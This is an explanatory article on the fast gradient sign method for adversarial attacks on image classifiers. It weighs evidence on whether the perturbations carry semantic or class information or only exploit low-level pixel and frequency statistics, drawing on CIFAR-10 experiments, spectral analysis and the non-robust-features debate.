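# Do FGSM adversarial perturbations act on semantic concepts or only on low-level pixel statistics?

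## What does FGSM do to an image, and what would count as a semantic effect?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds a faint pattern to an image to make a classifier mislabel it. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, using the classifier's gradients to choose each direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method with a photograph of a panda that looks the same to a person before and after the change. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the figures reproduced in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

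Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and they disagree about what the added pattern does. It may contain features of a gibbon that the network detects and people miss, or it may only change combinations of pixels that one particular network happens to be sensitive to.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities, and the class with the highest value becomes the label (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*).

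The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct answer. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If a network gives an airplane image a probability of 0.9 for "airplane", the loss is about 0.11, and if the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

The gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if each input to the calculation increased slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An FGSM attacker leaves the weights unchanged, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss, as Sen and Dasgupta (2023) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*. This requires access to the network's weights or to a similar substitute network.

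### The FGSM step

The whole method fits on one line:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x' the attacked one, y the correct class, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if raising that pixel value would raise the loss, −1 if lowering it would, and 0 if the entry is zero. Epsilon (ε) is the step size.

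This example uses four pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with epsilon at 8/255. The gradients are invented and give the rise in loss per full-range change in a pixel's value.

| Value before | Gradient | Sign | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.50 | + | 128 |
| 37 | −0.02 | − | 29 |
| 252 | +0.30 | + | 255 |
| 200 | −1.10 | − | 192 |

The fourth gradient is 55 times as large as the second, but both values move by 8. The third value should have gone to 260, but the maximum brightness is 255, so the attacker cuts it off there, a routine step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as value-clipping. If we multiply each change by its gradient and add the results, we predict that these four changes will raise the loss by about 0.05. That is a very small rise, but an image has thousands of values, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute FGSM's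 success to networks behaving almost linearly, which lets the small contributions add up.

The FGSM formula has no explicit term for wings, fur or sky, but its gradient depends on everything the network has learned, so the perturbation could still reflect them. Only experiments can settle whether the gradient's signs follow object parts or meaningless texture.

The formula above is the untargeted form, which pushes the image away from its correct class and accepts whatever label comes next. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets it beside the targeted form:

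x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

Now t is a class the attacker chooses, and the minus sign lowers the loss for that class. If an untargeted attack makes the network classify an airplane as a bird, the calculation included no term for "bird", and the result depended on where the network's class boundaries lay. A targeted attack can aim at "bird" directly, so bird-like structure in its perturbation would be less surprising.

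### PGD and the C&W attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack often discussed alongside FGSM, takes many small gradient-sign steps instead of one large one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point near the image, recompute the gradient after every step, and pull back any pixel value that has moved more than epsilon from the original. For CIFAR-10 images, they trained against seven PGD steps of size 2 with an epsilon of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. PGD finds errors that FGSM misses. On one network they had trained to resist attack, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

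The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network give a chosen label, whereas FGSM fixes the size of the change in advance and accepts whatever error results. C&W minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where x is the image, δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, f is a term that drops to zero or below only when the network gives the target label, and the constant c balances the two terms. In one evaluation, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. FGSM takes one step, and they describe it as designed for speed, not for finding the smallest perturbation. An FGSM perturbation is therefore usually larger than it needs to be, so a visible or measurable effect on the image's content could come from the extra size and have little to do with why the network erred.

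### CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 16/255

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small labelled photographs collected by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 6,000 colour images, and the full set is divided into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. FGSM raises or lowers each number by the same amount, except where the gradient is zero or clipping limits the change.

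At 8/255, each colour value shifts by about 3% of the full brightness range, and at 16/255 by about 6%. On an enlarged image, this looks like faint coloured grain, which is coarser at 16/255. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) call attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 imperceptible. At 16/255, they find that some attacked images look unchanged while others look partly altered, such as a frog with some deer-like features. At 32/255, the changes are obvious, and in many cases a person would give the image a different label.

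A perturbation of 8/255 is probably too large to call "imperceptible". *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people and showed them an image perturbed by that amount as an example of a highly perturbed picture, though its images came from a dataset with 200 classes, not from CIFAR-10. Even so, a viewer who notices the grain may still recognize the object.

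The size of an epsilon value also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.1, with an average probability of 96.6% assigned to the wrong labels. They had rescaled the pixel data, so their 0.1 does not convert directly to 25.5 on the 0–255 scale.

### Four meanings of "semantic effect"

A claim that FGSM has a semantic effect can mean any of the following:

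1. A person sees different content in the attacked image.
2. The perturbation carries class information, meaning patterns from which a network can learn or predict an object class, visible or not.
3. Concept representations inside the attacked network change.
4. A second model, which the attacker did not use, links the image to different concepts.

Only human judgment can settle whether people see different content in a perturbed image, and the size of the perturbation is a poor substitute. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) illustrates this with two perturbations of equal size on ImageNet photographs, one invisible and one that changes what the picture shows. Even 8/255, a supposedly safe size, can alter content. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues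 examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their most robust network and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. The count is rough, because the judges were three members of the team and GPT-4. It also shouldn't be applied to FGSM on an ordinary network, because the attack was stronger than FGSM and the network had gone through adversarial training (training on attacked images), which seems to matter a good deal.

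The perturbation can also be viewed on its own, without the image underneath. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a pattern computed from one network looks like noise, while an average over many networks shows recognisable object shapes. People can find an object in the averaged pattern even when the attacked photograph still looks normal to them.

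Class information need not be visible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well in ordinary data but that people cannot make sense of and a tiny change can reverse. A simple case from Goodfellow and colleagues shows how this could happen. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. The most damaging pattern for such a model is the sign of each of its weights, so the attacker uses what the model uses to separate the digits. Adding this pattern to the images raised the error to 99%, yet people would not readily connect the pattern with 3s or 7s.

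Showing that FGSM changes a concept representation inside the network requires more than showing that it changes the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In most classifiers, the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations below it. The bird score can overtake the airplane score only if those activations change in a way that favors the bird weights over the airplane weights. Every successful attack must therefore change something concept-like just below the output. The claim that FGSM acts on concepts becomes interesting for earlier layers, and for concepts that are not class labels, such as wings.

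Under the fourth meaning, an effect is semantic if it changes how strongly a separate model links the image to a concept. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as "an abstract and semantic representation of a characteristic or feature". It calls this change concept shift and measures it with ALBEF, a model trained on 14.1 million captioned images. ALBEF can score an image against words like "airplane", "body" or "sky", and it shares no weights with the network under attack.

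### One airplane, four answers

Chang and colleagues used FGSM at 16/255 to attack a convolutional image classifier on CIFAR-10, and selected airplane images that the classifier now labelled "bird". ALBEF's concept scores for these images had changed, more for "body" and "sky" than for "airplane", which is a semantic effect in the fourth sense.

The analysis uses ALBEF's scores, not human labels, so it does not establish that a person would see a bird. Addepalli and colleagues associate altered appearance at this strength with attacks on adversarially trained networks. The target here was a standard network, so most people would probably still see an airplane, perhaps a grainy one. ALBEF's scores also do not establish whether the perturbation contains bird patterns that a new network could learn from. Chang and colleagues conclude that the attacked network relies heavily on "body" and "sky"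 to recognise airplanes. They infer this from ALBEF's scores and may be right, but ALBEF might respond to grain over a pale background in a way that the attacked network does not.

The new label cannot show whether the perturbation adds bird-like structure or exploits an accident in this network's weights, because either could change the label. Chang and colleagues studied only successful attacks, meaning those that changed the label, so every image in their sample is consistent with both explanations. An accident is plausible, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights, and both kinds produce a wrong label.

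A change in the predicted label from "airplane" to "bird" is weaker evidence of a semantic effect than it seems. A CIFAR-10 classifier must choose one of ten object classes, so any damage to the image that stops it from predicting "airplane" will make it predict another object. Birds, like airplanes, often appear against the sky, and "bird" may already have been the second most likely class before the attack.

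An unchanged label is equally unreliable evidence of whether an image's meaning has changed. Addepalli and colleagues describe perturbations that change what a person would call the image but not the network's prediction.

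## How does an FGSM perturbation differ from random noise?

Matched random noise changes every pixel value by the same amount as FGSM but with random signs. The two perturbations look alike to a person, but FGSM fools ordinary networks far more often. On the low-level view, this difference comes from how a network adds up thousands of small pixel changes, and concepts such as wings or sky play no part.

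### The arithmetic for a linear score

Suppose a classifier computes one score by multiplying each of the n pixel values by a weight and adding the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The score might stand for "bird" minus "airplane", so an attacker with an airplane image wants to raise it. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. FGSM gives each pixel value the sign of its own weight, which makes every product positive:

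w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With matched random noise, each product is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average change is zero. The signs are independent, which means that the variances of the products add up, and the standard deviation of the change is ε times the Euclidean length of w:

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average size of a weight is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The FGSM change is then about 0.80εσn and the typical random change about εσ√n. Their ratio is 0.80√n, which for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image comes to about 44. With σ at 0.01 and epsilon at 8/255, the figures are:

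| | FGSM | Matched random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each pixel value | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Signs that agree with the weights | all 3,072 | about 1,536, give or take 28 |
| Change in the score | 0.77 | 0 on average, standard deviation 0.017 |

Random noise would have to land 22 standard deviations from the average to have half the effect of an FGSM perturbation. The chance of that is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms. Goodfellow and colleagues call this build-up of small changes "accidental steganography", because a faint pattern aligned with the weights can outweigh much stronger signals that aren't.

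The FGSM perturbation and the random noise both consist of changes of +8 and −8 in roughly equal numbers, so the distribution of pixel changes cannot explain the attack. If an FGSM perturbation has more pluses than minuses, an experimenter can shuffle its values across the image to get a control with exactly the same counts. *SRAP* (2026), a study of perturbations meant to protect photographs from face-swapping software, compares PGD perturbations with shuffled copies in this way. It breaks each perturbation into simple row-and-column patterns, ordered by strength. Beyond the strongest few, the patterns are close in strength to those of a shuffled copy, though the paper notes that this does not prove the weaker patterns carry no useful signal.

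The effect of an FGSM perturbation depends on which pixel gets which sign. This is still a low-level explanation, because the derivation doesn't require the weights to mean anything.

### From the linear score to a network

The ratio of 44 is only a starting point because deep networks are not linear. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions, and the scores are linear within each region but change slope at its borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that the two lie in different regions, and that this line crosses more borders than a random one. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does rule out the literal claim that one linear piece covers both images, but counting borders doesn't measure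 how sharply the slope changes at each. If the changes are slight, the scores can still be nearly linear between the two images.

A training experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that sign placement matters in networks too. They trained one classifier of handwritten digits on images with random noise of plus or minus epsilon at every pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%. If the attack depended only on the size of the pixel changes, training on random changes of the same size should have helped much more.

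The best theoretical support for the low-level view comes from networks that have learned nothing. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d from the image x, where d is the number of input values. That quantity is the root-mean-square pixel value. Up to a constant factor, then, the whole perturbation is about as long as one typical pixel value, which is essentially the shortest distance possible. A single gradient step finds it. (The step in their proof is ordinary gradient descent, without FGSM's sign function.)

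A network with random weights has no concept of a bird or an airplane, so vulnerability to a one-step gradient attack does not require concepts. A trained network could have the same geometric weakness and still produce perturbations that reflect what it has learned about objects.

### Error rates under FGSM and under noise

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, mixed FGSM with random noise at the same epsilon. They ranked each image's pixel values by the size of their gradients, then gave the top k percent the correct FGSM sign and the rest a random one, with k ranging from 0 (random noise) to 100 (FGSM). They tested this with epsilon at 12/255 on 962 CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. With the correct sign for the top 30% and random signs for the rest, the network misclassified about 70% of the images.

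The linear model makes this less surprising. With Gaussian weights, the largest 30% by magnitude account for about 58% of the sum of |w|, and the contributions of the other pixels, whose signs are random, nearly cancel. The size of the change at each pixel is fixed throughout the experiment, and only the number of correct signs varies.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on several image datasets, and allowed the noise to be larger. For CIFAR-10, they trained networks that each told two classes apart, such as airplanes and cats. A gradient-based attack fooled these networks on about 90% of test images. For each of those images, they measured the length of the smallest successful perturbation and then tried 2,000 random ones.

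| Maximum length of the noise, relative to the attack | Fooled images that any of 2,000 random draws also changed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

The table's values are medians over pairs of classes. They are Euclidean lengths, and the attack was not FGSM at a fixed epsilon, so the table does not give an accuracy at 8/255. Even at twice the attack's size and with 2,000 attempts, the noise rarely succeeds.

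The gap is narrower than linear theory predicts, though. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that a linear classifier tolerates random noise about √d times as long as the most damaging perturbation, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that is 55 times. The figure for FGSM is 44 because FGSM changes every value by the same amount, while the most damaging perturbation of a given length changes each value in proportion to its weight. At ten times the attack's length, noise would cross a flat boundary only if it landed about 5.5 standard deviations out, which would almost never happen in 2,000 tries. Yet Sutton and colleagues saw 40% of images fail. Either the boundaries curve or the attack often missed the shortest path across them, so 44 is best treated as a rough guide.

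The evidence better supports the prediction that the gap grows with the number of pixels. Images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, have 150,528 values at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. Sutton and colleagues found that random noise ten times as long as the attack fooled a standard ImageNet network on 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

Random noise can also cause misclassification if it is strong enough. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 96.3% of clean images correctly, but only 67.7%, averaged over five noise strengths, when the images had shot noise, which imitates the grain of a photograph taken in low light. Some of the effect of a strong FGSM perturbation may therefore be damage that random noise would also cause, even if most of the label changes depend on the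 gradient's signs.

### The spatial frequencies of a perturbation

Shuffling the pixels of an FGSM perturbation keeps their values but changes how neighbouring values relate. The attack may depend on a general property of the original arrangement, such as very fine texture. Researchers usually examine this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high-frequency waves describe changes from one pixel to the next.

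The spectrum gives the strength of each wave. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reduces it to a single curve by transforming each colour channel of a perturbation, averaging the power over waves of the same frequency in every direction, and dividing by the total. In natural photographs, power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, so most of it lies in the broad shapes. Random noise has a flat spectrum because each pixel's value is independent of its neighbours.

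Yin and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found that the successful perturbations had power spread evenly across frequencies. Random noise has the same kind of spectrum, and both contain much more fine detail than a photograph, but only the perturbations reliably change the label. The spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where its peaks fall, so two perturbations with the same spectrum can have different signs at the same pixel.

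Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found a somewhat different result for CIFAR-10 in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. They applied a related transform to the gradients of standard networks. The CIFAR-10 gradients leaned towards higher frequencies, while those for ImageNet and a smaller version of it lay in the low to middle range. The difference persisted when they shrank the ImageNet images, which suggests that image size alone does not cause it. Removing 90% of the lowest frequency band during training reduced accuracy by about 2% for a CIFAR-10 network and about 35% for an ImageNet network.

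The sign step in FGSM adds some high-frequency content to the perturbation. It turns a gradient that rises and falls smoothly across an image into blocks of +1 and −1, and the sharp edges between blocks contain high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues note the same effect in their own sign-based attack. The fine grain in an FGSM perturbation therefore comes partly from the method, regardless of what the network responds to.

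Most of this work used PGD, but *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) included FGSM, with four network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It divided images into frequency bands using wavelets, which are short wave patterns, and compared clean and attacked images in each band. On all three datasets, the images differed most in the finer parts of the low-frequency range. This seems to conflict with the contrast between datasets, but the study compared whole images rather than perturbations alone, so a band where the photograph has little power will show low similarity even if the perturbation is no stronger there than elsewhere.

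*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) computed spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and again found that the standard ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The spectrum also depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image through the compressed code of a generative model, which produces perturbations concentrated near zero frequency, while perturbations from the pixel-based attacks in its comparison spread to higher frequencies.

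Two other studies restricted PGD to low or high frequencies, on models that handle both images and text. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), low-frequency attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, needed about 16/255 to match the damage of high-frequency attacks at 2/255. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found almost equal success at 8/255, with 79% for low frequencies and 82% for high ones. The models and tests differ, but the results are compatible if high-frequency attacks need a smaller perturbation and 8/255 is enough for either kind. Low-frequency attacks worked in both studies, so an attack evidently does not need fine texture.

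The spectrum seems to follow what the network has learned to use. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that perturbations closely resemble the attacked model's own sensitivity to each frequency, which varies with the dataset, the training and the design. The clearest test of the dataset's role comes from a thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), which swapped the high and low frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and trained a network on the result. The frequencies of the perturbations swapped too. (The network was undergoing adversarial training at the time, so its perturbations on normal CIFAR-10 images had a low-frequency part to begin with.)

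An FGSM perturbation depends on where the training images hold information that helps with classification. This counts against the simplest low-level view, that the attack is just high-frequency noise to which all networks are sensitive. The information may not be semantic in a human sense, though, because a dataset can have useful patterns that no person would name.

### Surface statistics

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) proposed that a network can classify new images well and still fail on adversarial ones because it learns superficial statistics, including Fourier spectra, that the training and test photographs share. Such a network can score highly on the test set without learning what an airplane is, and an adversarial perturbation would then destroy the superficial cues it relies on.

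To test this, they made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10. One lacked the highest frequencies, and the other lacked a random tenth of all frequencies. People could still recognise the objects, according to the example images the paper presents. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all three. The figures are error rates:

| Training images | Original test images | High frequencies removed | Random frequencies removed |
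|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| High frequencies removed | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random frequencies removed | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three versions | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

A network trained on the original images made more than four times as many errors once the fine detail was gone, although the objects were still there. A deeper, 92-layer network had a similar gap. Training on all three versions of the images nearly closed the gap, which Jo and Bengio interpret as superficial robustness to these particular filters.

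Their stronger conclusion, that networks are not learning high-level abstractions, goes further than the table supports. The network trained on original images still classified about 77% of the heavily filtered ones correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something that survives the filter. A later paper, *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019), gives a more moderate account of the finding, attributing performance partly to high-level semantics and partly to surface statistics. The filters also remove information from an image, whereas FGSM adds a perturbation aimed at one network, so the experiment is evidence of a general weakness but does not test the attack itself.

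Surface statistics can also carry information about an image's class. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies, which look almost blank to a person, and the networks classified more than 50% of test images correctly. Fine texture that people can barely see is therefore enough to distinguish many of the 1,000 classes. A perturbation made of fine texture could look low-level and still carry class information, which is how Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features.

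The spectrum also doesn't fully describe what an image change does. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise", random noise with the same average spectrum as simulated fog, but training on it lowered accuracy on the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Real fog depends on the underlying image in ways the average spectrum leaves out. An FGSM perturbation also depends on the image, through the gradient.

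The damage a random perturbation does depends partly on its statistical structure. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compared several kinds of random change with equal energy on CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets. Changes that stayed within patterns already present in the image usually did less damage than independent pixel noise or shifts of whole rows and columns. A fair comparison with FGSM may therefore need more than one kind of noise.

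### Detecting an attacked image from its pixels

Simple statistics are often enough to identify an FGSM image. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring values might be 200 and 201. If FGSM raises the first by 8 and lowers the second by 8, they become 208 and 193, and the difference grows from 1 to 15. Such jumps occur all over the image. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so even a faint perturbation with a flat spectrum stands out there.

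Detectors look for these traces. *SpectralDefense* (2021) uses the Fourier spectrum of the image or of the network's internal activations, and on CIFAR-10 it outperformed earlier detectors on all five attacks tested. *FeatureLens* (2025) combines 51 measurements, most of which describe frequencies, brightness gradients, edges and texture. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) reports 99% accuracy for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 with a detector that uses the image's Fourier spectrum and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are.

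Detecting the irregularity does not show that it causes the misclassification. Adding random signs to the same patch of sky produces jumps of the same size, and a detector that relies on excess fine detail would probably flag that image too, but the classifier would usually still label it correctly.

An attack can also cause the error without producing a statistic the detector recognises. Shah and colleagues' detector fell to 50% accuracy on ImageNet against the C&W attack and DeepFool, another method that looks for small perturbations. That is no better than guessing if half the images are clean. The dataset changed along with the attacks, so either change could have contributed to the drop, but those attacks still fool classifiers. Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, and that this has led to many false claims of detection.

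JPEG compression discards much of an image's high-frequency content, and several groups proposed it as a defence after early successes. If it restores the correct label, the cause is still unclear, because compression may have helped by making the image less grainy or by scrambling the signs of the FGSM perturbation. An attacker who knows about the compression can move the perturbation to lower frequencies. Yin and colleagues expect errors to be easy to find there, because the standard network they tested was sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies.

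## Do the perturbations carry information about object classes?

An attack on an airplane image might add patterns that are more common in photographs of birds but don't depict a beak or a wing. Ilyas and colleagues tested for such patterns, which they call non-robust features, by training a new network on perturbed images labeled with the class the perturbation targeted instead of the class of the visible object.

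### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. The number could measure how furry the image looks, or it could measure something no person has a word for. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

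E stands for the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs but does not stay useful under attack. Suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.5 for some faint texture, so the texture is useful on ordinary photographs. If changing each pixel value by 8/255 can lower that average by 2, an attack can bring it down to −1.5, and the texture then points to the wrong class.

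Training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it classify images, even one that a small perturbation can reverse. If networks rely on textures of this kind, an attacker who follows the gradient will tend to reverse them, and the perturbation will contain the texture of another class.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 has five steps:

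1. Train an ordinary classifier on the normal training images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and perturb the image until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images alone.
5. Test the new network on clean test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. For example, an ordinary-looking airplane might be labelled "automobile". If the perturbations were meaningless outside the first classifier, the new network could learn nothing from them that would help it classify clean photographs.

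Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version, they drew each target at random from the ten classes. In the other, they used the next class in the list, so the target was "automobile" for every airplane, "bird" for every automobile, and so on. They repeated both versions with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained classifier.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
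|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Random targets, ordinary classifier | 63.3% |
| Shifted targets, ordinary classifier | 43.7% |
| Random targets, adversarially trained classifier | 25.2% |
| Shifted targets, adversarially trained classifier | 5.8% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. With random targets, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so the new network has to get most of its 63.3% from the perturbations. However, some of that accuracy could come from a slight visible trace of the target class added by the attack. The network can use this trace because nothing else visible predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a small effect of this kind, which Gabriel Goh had measured.

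The shifted version is a stricter test because learning from the visible objects leads to wrong predictions. A network that learned only from the objects would classify a clean airplane as an automobile and score close to zero. The new network instead predicted the true class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the objects.

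The adversarially trained classifier is a control. A perturbation of the same size hardly changes its predictions, so the attack is unlikely to add useful patterns from the target class. In the shifted version, the new network gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the test images, as expected if it had learned from the visible objects.

The result also holds on other datasets. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted ones. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect", the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

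All of these results come from targeted PGD with 100 steps, not FGSM. The attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is about 2.3/255 per value. A single-step FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has a length of about 1.74, more than three times the PGD limit.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Attacks often transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one network also fools another. This is one reason to doubt that the new network learned the first classifier's quirks rather than patterns in the photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that adversarial examples carry over to networks with different designs and training sets. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted images and found that the designs that learned most were also fooled most often by the original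 attack. Both results would follow if different networks pick up the same fragile patterns from photographs.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied in the online journal *Distill* with an attack that breaks this link. He trained one CIFAR-10 network to attack and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack lowers the sum of two losses:

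L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class t. The second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ predicting the true class y, so the attacker looks for a change that fools only f. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted version of the relabelling experiment, with ordinary PGD for comparison.

| Attack | Success on f | Success on a separately trained network | Trained on relabelled images: true class | Trained on relabelled images: shifted class |
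|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| New attack, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| New attack, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools f almost every time, but a network trained on the attacked images learns to associate the visible objects with their shifted labels and learns almost nothing about the true classes.

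The 2.5% figure may understate how much information about object classes these perturbations carry. The second term rewards any change that raises the ten other networks' confidence in the original class, so the attack could be adding airplane patterns to airplane images. Those patterns would make the shifted labels easier to learn. Even so, the attack makes f predict the target class without adding patterns that other networks associate with that class.

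Nakkiran also made a dataset without fragile class patterns. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel value by up to 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran then trained a deep network until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 changed this network's answer on almost every test image. The same kind of network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

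He also objects to the definition of non-robust features. He argues that every dataset has them under that definition, because for any robust feature one can invent a fragile one that agrees with it on all the real images. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such artificial features. They rely instead on the experiment, in which such a feature would not have helped the new network classify clean photographs.

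In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas et al. say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that his perturbations do not transfer between models and that models trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, which fits the link they had found between transfer and learning. This seems right, and the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Nakkiran also concludes that standard PGD finds useful features, and that "bugs", adversarial examples that don't rely on such features, are abundant too.

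In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues stress that their new network's predictions followed the perturbation more often than the visible object, by 43.7% to 16.2%. This is weaker evidence about FGSM, because in Nakkiran's repeat with PGD at 8/255 the predictions followed the visible object more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The perturbations still carried class information, since a network that ignored them would have scored near zero on the true classes.

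### From PGD to a single step

Nakkiran's PGD at 8/255 is the closest of these attacks to FGSM. It starts from the unaltered image and takes ten steps of 2/255, each following the sign of the gradient, so its first step is a targeted FGSM step at 2/255. The later steps correct the direction and may supply much of the class information, so the 23.7% figure cannot be applied directly to FGSM.

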